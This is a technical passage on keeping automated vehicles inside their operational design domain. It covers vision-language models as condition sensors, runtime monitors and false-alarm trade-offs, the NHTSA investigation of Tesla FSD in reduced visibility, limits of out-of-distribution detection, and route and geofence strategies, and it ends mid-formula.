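An ODD can contain hundreds of attributes, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of resources. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, might be able to check them all from a written list. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models as "ODD sensors" without training them for the task.

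The researchers collected 2,320 public images, ten for each of 232 concepts. Of the concepts, 96 concern scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs and 12 weather. The other 42 are "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. They left out pedestrians, vehicles and other moving things, for which good detectors already exist. They gave each image one label for its main concept and measured recall, the share of images for which the model's answer included that label.

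The instructions given to the model had a large effect on recall. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given all 232 concepts in one plain list. The best method raised recall to 0.73 by dividing the list among five "experts", each with its own instructions for reasoning step by step. But it used over 24,000 tokens of text per image and submitted the image five times, which would be slow and expensive in a moving vehicle. Asking the model to classify the type of street first reduced recall to 0.22, because a mistake about the street carried over into later answers.

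The researchers then gave the best instructions to all four models. GPT-4o scored slightly lower in this comparison than in the earlier test.

| Recall by category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Road markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
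| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| All concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Gemini did worst on weather, GPT-4o and Maverick on road markings, and Molmo on trigger conditions. Molmo also did poorly on road damage and counting lanes. Maverick's lead on weather is based on only 120 images, so the gap between it and Gemini is about ten images.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve alone as an on-board ODD sensor. They recommend using the models offline instead, for example to audit a route before a vehicle drives it, when people can correct the errors. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the test was easier than driving in some respects, because the researchers chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, whereas a vehicle has to recognise snow at dusk through a dirty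 lens.

A vehicle takes many images of the same scene. If a model missed a condition in 27 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, it would miss the condition in three consecutive frames only 2 per cent of the time. But these frames come from the same camera in the same weather, so whatever hides the condition in one frame will often hide it in the next.

Recall also doesn't count false detections, which Ünal and colleagues measured on Mapillary Vistas, a public set of street photographs with labelled objects. Its categories are fewer and more familiar, and every model scored higher on it. Gemini found 97.7 per cent of the objects, but 29 per cent of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2 per cent, and 18 per cent of its detections were wrong. The researchers preferred GPT-4o because a false detection could make a vehicle stop needlessly, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

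That reasoning holds for things an ODD forbids, such as roadworks, but the effect is reversed for things it requires. If the ODD requires lane markings and the model detects markings that have worn away, the false detection hides the vehicle's exit from the ODD. A developer therefore needs the rates of false and missed detections for each attribute, as well as the rule that uses the attribute, and an overall score provides neither.

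### Learning a monitor from simulated exits

All the methods so far compare a named attribute with a chosen limit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of camera-based aircraft landing, notes that developers may instead monitor the range and distribution of a model's input data, and that the boundaries set in these two ways do not always match.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often use a learned model because nobody can specify its domain well. In that case, they may not know which limits to list.

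They can learn the limits from simulation. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that treats the driving software as a black box, so the developer needs no access to its internal workings. Suppose the software keeps a car in its lane. The developer writes a requirement in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the car is never more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for longer than two seconds". The method then has four steps:

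1. Simulate many drives in different conditions and record where the car breaks the requirement.
2. Train a monitor, for example a decision tree, to predict these failures from signals that the real car can observe.
3. Run new simulations and look for counterexamples, which are drives where the monitor's prediction was wrong.
4. Simulate more drives like the counterexamples, retrain the monitor and repeat.

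The requirement can refer to facts available only in the simulator, such as the car's exact distance from the centre of the lane, but the monitor relies on signals such as image brightness and steering angle. It uses a sequence of these signals to predict that the car is about to leave the conditions in which the software is safe, so the alarm can come before the failure. The alarm has to come early enough to leave the vehicle the distance it needs to respond. Its developers tried the method on an automated driving task.

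Fresh simulations can also provide a statistical guarantee. If a developer tests the finished monitor on n independent drives, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε. To keep that chance below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

drives. For an error rate accurate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 18,445 drives, which is practical in simulation.

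The guarantee covers only drives from the same simulated distribution. If the simulator never produces low sun on wet asphalt, the guarantee does not cover drives in those conditions. The overall error rate can also mislead when exits are rare. If one drive in 200 contains an exit, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of drives. The developer should therefore bound the rates of missed exits and false alarms separately, and simulate enough exits to do so.

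People also need to check the limits that a monitor has learned. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine the limits for their parking car, and publish some of the rules. For the same ranges of light, fog and sun angle, one rule returns "No" at any speed above 43.79 km/h, and another returns "Yes" above 56.64 km/h if the rain value is at most 1.84. Both rules apply to a car at 60 km/h in light rain. A decision tree should give one verdict for each input, so the published list probably contains an error. Such a conflict is at least easy to find in rules like these, which is a good reason to prefer a small tree to a neural network here.

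### Missed exits and false alarms

A monitor with low error rates can still be difficult to use, because most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a lorry leaves its ODD once per 1,000 hours of driving and the monitor misses 5 per cent of these exits, or one per 20,000 hours. Suppose also that the monitor checks the conditions once a minute and that 0.1 per cent of its checks inside the ODD produce a false alarm. In 1,000 hours, its 60,000 checks would produce about 60 false alarms and an average of 0.95 true ones, so only about one alarm in 64 would be real.

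A lorry that drives ten hours a day would have a false alarm about every 17 hours of driving, or roughly three every five working days. If each one made it stop, the operator would soon want a less sensitive monitor. A fleet of 10,000 such lorries would have 6,000 false alarms and five missed exits a day.

Changing the sensitivity exchanges one kind of error for the other. Suppose the monitor combines its readings into a score, and that the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 inside the ODD and on 4.74 after an exit. The monitor raises the alarm when the score is above a threshold c. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, then

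false alarm rate per check = 1 − Φ(c)

miss rate per exit = Φ(c − 4.74)

if each exit gets one decisive check. The middle row of the table is the original example.

| Threshold c | Exits missed | Hours per missed exit | False alarms per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 15.4% | 6,500 | 6 |
| 3.09 | 5% | 20,000 | 60 |
| 2.41 | 1% | 100,000 | 480 |

Changing the threshold to cut false alarms to a tenth triples the missed exits, while changing it to cut missed exits to a fifth multiplies the false alarms by eight. No threshold improves both. Reducing both requires scores that separate the two conditions more clearly, which usually means better sensors or better use of their data.

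Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, or about one false alarm per 16,700 hours. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since dirt on a sensor can affect every check until someone cleans it. The lorry would also drive for at least another minute after the first alarm, and an exit lasting less than a minute could never trigger the second.

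### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is investigating this kind of failure in vehicles using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) on public roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of the investigation. A person has to supervise FSD at all times, so it is a driver assistance system and not an ADS in the J3016 sense. But it includes a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

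NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By 18 March 2026, when it moved the case to the next stage, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

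These findings concern an alleged defect. NHTSA has not established a miss rate, and the nine crashes are not enough to calculate one because nobody has published how often the cars met similar conditions and gave a proper warning. The number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is looking at six more crashes that may be related.

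NHTSA is now conducting an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of the evidence that a safety argument about exit detection would need. The agency wants to know how long the software takes to detect reduced visibility after an obscurity comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot detect. It also asks for the detection thresholds and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

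In one request, NHTSA asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false detections, and the needless braking they cause, affected the rate of missed detections. This is the trade-off in the table above. In another, it asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A correct detection is of little use if the supervising driver does not notice the alert.

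Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, with the investigation still open, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about false detections.

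## Recognising conditions that nobody listed

NHTSA could ask Tesla for the thresholds at which its software reports glare and fog because those conditions were already known. Nobody can set a threshold for a condition that nobody has thought of, such as mud in the case of the port lorry, whose definition doesn't mention it. The containment premise is still true only if the lorry notices the mud.

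### The regress argument

The objection to this requirement has four steps:

1. An unlisted condition can make the vehicle unsafe without crossing any written limit.
2. To notice it, the vehicle needs a monitor that responds to something nobody described.
3. Engineers design and test this monitor for some range of conditions, so it has limits of its own.
4. Nobody can list everything outside those limits either. The vehicle therefore needs another monitor for the monitor, and the argument returns to step 2.

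Connected Places Catapult took the third step in 2020, with its example of an asteroid landing on a motorway. Its version ends at that step, with one monitor and some remaining risk. The asteroid is an easy case in one respect, because a vehicle that brakes for any large object or hole in its path would probably stop without identifying the asteroid. Mud is a harder case because a muddy road can look much like a wet one.

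Christensen and colleagues encountered the fourth step when they kept neural networks out of their data-derived ODD, because a learned detector "would itself require another ODD". Their fixed formula is also limited, since it uses only measured parameters and would not detect the mud. The regress therefore applies to any monitor with a limited set of inputs, whether or not it learns.

How serious the regress is depends on how hard each new monitor's task is. If recognising novelty is as hard as driving, adding another monitor only moves the problem to that monitor, but if it is much easier, engineers may be able to stop after one or two rounds.

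### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognise unfamiliar conditions without needing a list of them, by comparing each new input with the training data. The detector calculates a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The main methods differ in what they score.

**Output confidence.** An image classifier produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores f₁ to f_K into proportions that add up to 1:

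pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The simplest detector flags an image if its largest softmax proportion is low. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 for "lorry", "car" and "bus" give a largest proportion of 0.997, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. But the proportions depend only on the differences between scores, so 0, −6 and −7 also give 0.997, even though no class scored well. Energy-based detectors instead use the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. This is about 8 for the first set of scores and almost 0 for the last, so a threshold can separate them.

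**Distance.** Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far a new image's features z lie from the training average μ, allowing for the spread Σ of the training features:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training images, or draw boxes around the training features and flag whatever falls outside them.

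A density-based detector estimates how often each value of some quantity occurred in training and flags rare values. The quantity can be as simple as an image's brightness.

**Reconstruction** methods train a network called an autoencoder to compress its training images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The network should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error triggers the alarm.

These methods can detect mud even if nobody listed it as a condition, but only if the mud changes the score. An autoencoder might reconstruct a smooth brown surface very well, in which case the reconstruction error would stay low and the mud would not be detected.

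### Results from a landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The OOD monitor checked four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flagged values that were extreme in the training data. The last monitor drew boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections and flagged features outside the boxes.

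The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, by a strict measure of how closely its outline matched the runway.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
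| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors removed almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. The error rate on the images they accepted was therefore only slightly lower than on the full set. The OOD monitor by itself did little better than discarding a fifth of the images at random. This monitor was deliberately simple, and a more elaborate detector might well do better.

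A further test added artificial brightness, blur, fog and noise. With the mildest noise, the OOD monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the network was still right on about 68 per cent of them. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of the images, and the monitor detected fewer than one in six of these errors. It also gave about as many false alarms as on the clean images, so the blur probably barely changed the four properties. Those properties act as a short ODD definition for the monitor, and frosted blur is a condition that this definition doesn't list. The study concludes that monitors of all three types still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

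### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A better OOD detector would not fully solve this, because a model can be correct on unusual inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside this scope, whether or not they resemble the training data.

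To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones, and ran two networks on every pairing. Since they knew which set each image came from, they could reject every unusual image and accept every ordinary one. When the unusual images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in at least half of the 18 trials. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images, in what Hodge and colleagues would call the faulty areas of the model.

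A perfect OOD detector can also reject too much. In one series, Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38 per cent. Nothing in the images determines which step first counts as out of distribution. A detector that rejected everything from the first step onwards would discard many correct answers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a similar name, "out-of-model-scope", for a different test, which checks whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features its answer should depend on. An image can look normal and produce a confident runway position while those features are absent, in which case the proposed monitor would discard the result. This could catch errors that confidence scores miss, but it would not catch every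 error, since a network can have the right features and still combine them wrongly.

A monitor that detects every error a model makes, without false alarms, must be as hard to build as a perfect model. If a model answers yes or no to the question "Is the lane clear?", reversing its answer at each alarm from such a monitor would give a perfect lane detector. A practical monitor therefore has to be imperfect, for example by rejecting some correct answers as well.

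### What learning theory rules out

Perhaps the detectors are poor only because the field is young. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any method could work for every kind of novelty. In their setting, the learner receives n examples from the training distribution and none from outside it. In use, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from outside. The average loss, or risk, is

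R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is the risk on ordinary inputs and R_out the risk on the others. OOD detection is learnable for a set of possible worlds if one method approaches the best achievable risk as n grows, at a rate that holds in all of those worlds.

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable when every possible world is allowed. The proof relies on overlap between ordinary and unusual inputs. Suppose a diesel spill produces exactly the same camera images as wet asphalt. The detector must either accept these images and miss every spill, or reject them and stop the lorry on every wet road. The better choice depends on how common spills are, which the detector cannot learn from the training data.

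Better sensors might remove the overlap, but there is an impossibility theorem for that case too. It makes three assumptions about the family of rules from which the learner chooses:

- For every input, at least one rule in the family flags it as unusual.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible combination.
- There is no upper limit on the number of inputs that a rule can accept as ordinary.

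A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning, but not here, because a finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and novelty may lie in any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that if the only assumption is that familiar and novel conditions do not overlap, no method works with any family of rules, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from world to world.

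The choice of threshold does not explain the impossibility results, which also hold for a measure that needs no threshold. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended their theorems to this measure, the probability that a detector ranks a random ordinary input above a random unusual one.

OOD detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. For example, suitable neural networks can learn it if the number of possible inputs is finite and in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to be of much practical use. A colour image with a million pixels and 256 levels per colour can take 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, a number with more than seven million digits.

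A more useful assumption is that everything unusual lies more than some distance τ from everything ordinary. Garov and Chaudhuri's method then amounts to accepting an input only if it is within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unusual input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the ordinary region. Filling that region can take very many examples, because the number needed grows with each added coordinate, as the size of a test grid does.

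These theorems concern the worst case, so a detector may still recognise most of the novelties that real roads produce. They rule out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the novelty. An assumption such as "everything unusual is at least τ away" is itself a claim about conditions that nobody has described. A developer who relies on it has given the monitor an operational domain of its own, as the regress argument predicts, and that domain excludes mud that looks like wet asphalt.

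### Guarantees from abstaining

A system might not need to recognise novelty if it answered only when it was sure to be right. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary test inputs. In the simplest case, the correct answer is "yes" inside an unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. If the training data contain "yes" at 3 and 7 and "no" at 1 and 9, the interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 7 and 9. A system that abstains in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors, whatever the distribution of test inputs.

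In general, let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. The learner produces a classifier and a rule for abstaining such that, with high probability,

(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε

This holds for any Q, provided the correct answers follow a fixed rule from a family with finite VC dimension d. The learner needs labelled inputs from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It trains a classifier, then looks for other rules that agree with the classifier on the training data but disagree with it on many of the inputs from Q. It abstains on any input where such a rule disagrees with the classifier.

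A collection of new inputs is essential because a single input may not reveal an unlisted condition. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from patients with a new disease. Each scan may look normal by itself, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. A lorry that comes round a bend onto mud has no such collection. It has a few seconds of nearly identical images and must decide at once whether to slow down. The operator could gather the fleet's images overnight and update the rule. That would be too late for the first lorry, though it might protect later ones.

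The collection may also have to be very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is proportional to √(d/n). If d is one million, reducing ε to one in 10,000 would take about 10¹⁴ inputs. There is also no fixed limit on how often the system abstains in new conditions. If Q is completely different from P, the system may reject every input, which for a vehicle means stopping whenever the conditions are new.

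The assumption of a fixed rule also excludes some of the cases that matter most. If a traffic-light detector receives only a small image of a red lamp, that image means "stop" when the lamp is at a junction and nothing when it is on the back of a flatbed lorry. No function of the image alone is right in both places, so the guarantee does not apply. Giving the detector a wider view that includes the lorry could restore the guarantee.

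Related methods accept or reject a whole set of inputs at once. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), one algorithm rejects the set if too many inputs fall where plausible rules disagree. Early methods could reject a set because of a minuscule change, so *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) developed versions that must accept small changes. For a vehicle, such a test should be run before deployment. The port lorry's developer could collect a month of unlabelled recordings from the route, then test whether the model is fit to use there. The test would not account for a spill that happened after the recordings were made.

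If nothing is assumed about the training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole routes gives an efficient method for judging single images, and vice versa, although the first task sounds easier. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Both tasks also face serious computational barriers, even when the correct rule is a flat boundary between two classes.

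*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to driving. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may insert any number of strange ones. The learner must immediately answer or abstain, and it is not penalised for abstaining on an inserted input. Goel and colleagues call detecting an outlier from one sample "nearly impossible". Their learner avoids that task by abstaining when its remaining uncertainty about the correct rule is high, regardless of where the input came from.

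Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) derived the best possible results in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep both mistakes and needless abstentions low. Over a million inputs, with a VC dimension of 1, their formula gives at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions.

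A vehicle's developer does not know the distribution of ordinary driving exactly, and without it the trade-off is much worse. Even if the adversary has to choose the strange inputs in advance, the learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T inputs. The developer can choose α between 0 and 1. For a million inputs and d = 1, leaving out constants, the choices include:

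| α | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/6 | 10 | 100,000 |

For some families of rules, no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The learner also improves by making mistakes and finding out the correct answers. This suits Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that guesses which part of a program to run next and wastes a little work when it is wrong. But a lorry that wrongly judges a road to be clear may crash before it can use what it learns.

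### Checks that need no name for the novelty

All of these methods look for novelty or uncertainty in a model's inputs. A more basic monitor might check only that the path ahead is physically clear, that different sensors agree, and that the system's predictions come true. Like an electrical fuse, which melts when the current is too high whatever caused the fault, it would not need to identify the cause of a problem. It could respond to a funeral procession without recognising it as one, and these checks may be far easier than driving.

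The flatbed lorry carrying traffic lights is a good example. At 50 miles an hour, an automated vehicle covers about 22 metres a second, so a fixed traffic light 60 metres ahead should be 38 metres ahead a second later. The lights on a lorry travelling at the same speed are still 60 metres ahead, so the prediction fails. The map also shows no junction there. Both checks catch a situation that nobody listed, and the path check keeps the vehicle a safe distance from the lorry in the meantime.

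*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* describes existing checks of this kind, such as flagging a detected object that has an implausible shape or vanishes between frames. These checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge. The paper also describes comparing independent sources as difficult for complex vision tasks, where engineers often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For instance, a laser scanner can confirm that a traffic light is there, but not that it is red.

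The next table applies the three checks to six conditions, assuming that the sensors work as designed. A "No" in any column would alert the vehicle.

| Unlisted condition | Does the path appear clear? | Do the sensors agree? | Do predictions come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a moving lorry | Yes, at a normal distance | No, the map shows no lights | No, the lights get no closer |
| Inflatable arch across the path | No | Yes | Yes |
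| Camera shaking on a worn mount | Yes, to the laser scanner | No | No |
| Transparent container in the dark | Yes, if every sensor misses it | Yes | Yes, until the impact |
| Mud on a bend | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the lorry turns or brakes hard |
| Bridge undermined by a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the deck gives way |

The checks fail on the container, which comes from Osborne and Hawkins's tests for an office robot, because sensors can all give the same wrong reading. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 per cent of obstacles independently, they both miss one obstacle in 10,000. But if a fifth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a transparent surface, they both miss about one in 500.

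Mud leaves the path clear but increases the distance the lorry needs to stop. With an assumed reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared on a good surface, the lorry stops from 50 miles an hour in about 72 metres. If mud reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the lorry needs about 147 metres. A monitor that checks 80 metres ahead would find the path clear, but the lorry would still be travelling at about 37 miles an hour when it reached an obstacle at that distance. Comparing predicted and actual braking would reveal the poor grip only once the lorry braked hard enough to reach the limit of that grip, because braking at 1 metre per second squared would go as predicted.

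At the bridge, the road surface is flat and intact, so a check of its shape finds nothing wrong. A resident beside it waving drivers back would stop most human drivers, but the monitor may classify the resident as a pedestrian who is outside the vehicle's path and moving much as predicted. The gesture's meaning is the relevant fact, and a monitor that could interpret any such gesture would need much of the understanding that the simpler checks were supposed to make unnecessary.

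### How far the regress goes

Let U be the set of conditions in which the vehicle would drive unsafely, and let Aᵢ be the set in which check i raises the alarm in time. The missed conditions are

U \ (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ)

Adding a check can shrink this set but not enlarge it, although it will usually add false alarms. A path check strict enough to find every small obstacle may also stop the lorry for a drink can. The regress argument shows that nobody can prove the set is empty, because a proof would require a complete description of U, but the argument does not show that the set is large.

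A monitor does not always need another, equally complicated monitor above it. The limits of a path check are mostly physical quantities, such as its range and the smallest object it can find. Engineers can vary these in tests, which is much easier than finding every situation that a learned driving system might misjudge. Schäfer and Cichon needed only 56 tests to expose the fault in one path check, the obstacle detector on their simulated locomotive.

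The regress therefore shows that the containment premise does not always hold, since some ODD exits will not trigger any check. Monitoring is still useful, because simple physical checks can catch many conditions that nobody listed. But they will miss conditions like the mud and the bridge, which are dangerous for reasons that none of the checks measures.

The size of this residue depends partly on the ODD. The same mud adds 75 metres to the stopping distance at 50 miles an hour, but only about 3.5 metres at 5 metres per second (about 11 miles an hour), where the distance grows from 7.5 to about 11 metres. A speed limit in the ODD can therefore remove much of the danger from mud, even if the person who wrote it never considered mud.

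## Preventing an exit, and stopping safely after one

Developers can enforce several ODD limits, such as a speed limit, with little or no recognition on the road. This supports the containment premise, because a monitor doesn't have to detect exits that cannot happen. Some exits will still happen, and the argument then depends on the safe exit premise.

### Four strategies on one route

A safety case that relies on an ODD also has to show that the system will stay inside it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) offers four generic strategies for showing this. Warg's *ESPLANADE* (2020), the final report of the Swedish project behind the paper, illustrates the simplest strategy with a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which developers can guarantee as part of the feature. The table applies all four strategies to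 the port lorry, assuming that its ODD also limits it to 50 miles an hour.

| Strategy | Condition | How the lorry stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the feature | No faster than 50 miles an hour | The software never requests a higher speed |
| Check it before accepting the trip | Daylight | The lorry leaves only if it can arrive before dusk |
| Define it statically | The port and the named roads | The route planner has no other roads to choose from |
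| Measure it during the trip | Rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour | A sensor raises the alarm at the limit |

Only the rain limit depends on recognising a condition from a moving vehicle, which leads to missed exits and false alarms. The other strategies can fail in other ways. Weak brakes could let the lorry exceed its speed limit on a long descent, a crash ahead could hold it on the road past dusk, and the police could divert it onto a road that is not on its map. A developer can also combine strategies, for example by checking the forecast before departure and measuring the rain on the way.

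### What a vehicle can predict

Connected Places Catapult considers an ODD "reasonable" if it contains only conditions people can predict before the vehicle commits to them. This test helps to show which exits a developer can prevent. Daylight easily meets it. If the lorry averages 40 miles an hour, its 30-mile trip takes 45 minutes. With an hour's allowance for delays and dusk at 4:15, it has to leave by 2:30. The developer can work out the latest departure time for every day of the year before the lorry moves.

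An ODD that excludes being overtaken fails the test. A lorry cannot prevent this exit because other drivers decide when to overtake, and slowing down to stop would only encourage more of them to do so.

Rain is harder to classify. Suppose 8 per cent of all possible trips would meet rain above the lorry's limit, but only 1 per cent of the trips that the dispatcher allows after checking the forecast. Over 500 trips, the check reduces the expected number of exits from 40 to five. The lorry still needs a rain sensor and a fallback for those five. Forecasts also have to cover the properties of rain that affect the vehicle. Connected Places Catapult found in 2020 that they did not provide physical details such as raindrop size, which relate more directly to that effect than visibility does.

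A vehicle does not have to commit to its whole route at once. If the lorry can pull into a lay-by every three miles, at 50 miles an hour it needs a reliable prediction for only the next 3.6 minutes. Rain is much easier to predict over a few minutes than over a day. Adding places to stop along a route can therefore make an ODD more reasonable without changing its text. More lay-bys would not help with overtaking, because it can begin within seconds.

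### Geofences, fences and tracks

A geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, is the usual way to define roads statically. It can enclose a whole city or a list of roads that engineers have assessed individually, although those roads may change afterwards. Connected Places Catapult points out that a geofence describes only physical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover weather or roadworks. Combined conditions are also awkward, because a vehicle that must avoid rural roads at night would need separate geofences for day and night.

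Digital maps can handle this combination. The NDS Association, which develops a standard for map data, describes an attribute that specifies whether automated driving is permitted on each road. The permission can depend on the time of day or the day of the week. For instance, a map might allow a motorway feature only outside peak hours. The vehicle then needs only its position and the time, which are much easier to measure accurately than snowfall.

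Controlled access keeps out some things a geofence cannot describe, but mostly through rules, which Connected Places Catapult says imply certain behaviour without guaranteeing it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires systems to deal with some hazards that its own conditions of use exclude. It covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without continuous input from the driver, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it. The driver can switch such a system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates opposing directions. But the regulation still requires the vehicle, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across in plain view. It also requires a strategy for a vehicle coming the wrong way down the lane.

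Physical control can go much further on a railway than on the lorry's 30 miles of public road, which its developer cannot wall off. The Copenhagen Metro has run without drivers since 2002. Its trains use tunnels, viaducts and fenced track, and never cross a road. At underground stations, doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track. People can still climb a fence, a bag can jam a door, snow can settle on outdoor rails, and smoke or water can enter a tunnel. This list is far shorter than a city street would need because of the walls, fences and doors, and a written ODD could not have shortened it by itself.

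Lorry companies get part of the benefit by choosing their roads carefully. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes a "hub-to-hub" service, like those of Aurora, Kodiak Robotics and Torc Robotics, in which lorries drive mainly on highways, with only short stretches of ordinary street at each end. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, at first only by day and in good weather, so it combined a static limit on roads with checks before departure. Highways have stable layouts and few traffic lights. According to Hans and Walter, the remaining difficulties are mostly temporary. Roadworks bring new lane markings and people holding signs that overrule the permanent ones, and after a crash a driver may have to ignore markings that are still there.

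### Stopping where the system cannot drive

If the lorry detects an exit in advance, it can stop while still inside its ODD, but in a sudden downpour it has to stop in conditions it was not designed to drive in. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with the example of an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD. A remote operator takes control and steers it between the barriers, but the radio connection fails halfway through. That leaves only the ADS, which needed the operator because it could not handle the site.

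Brettin and colleagues note that some would call it a paradox to rely on the ADS here. The difficulty is the same for an exit without a remote operator. Let D be the set of conditions in which the vehicle can drive, and F the set in which it can stop safely. If the alarm comes at time t and stopping takes T seconds, the safe exit premise requires

C(t, T) ⊆ F

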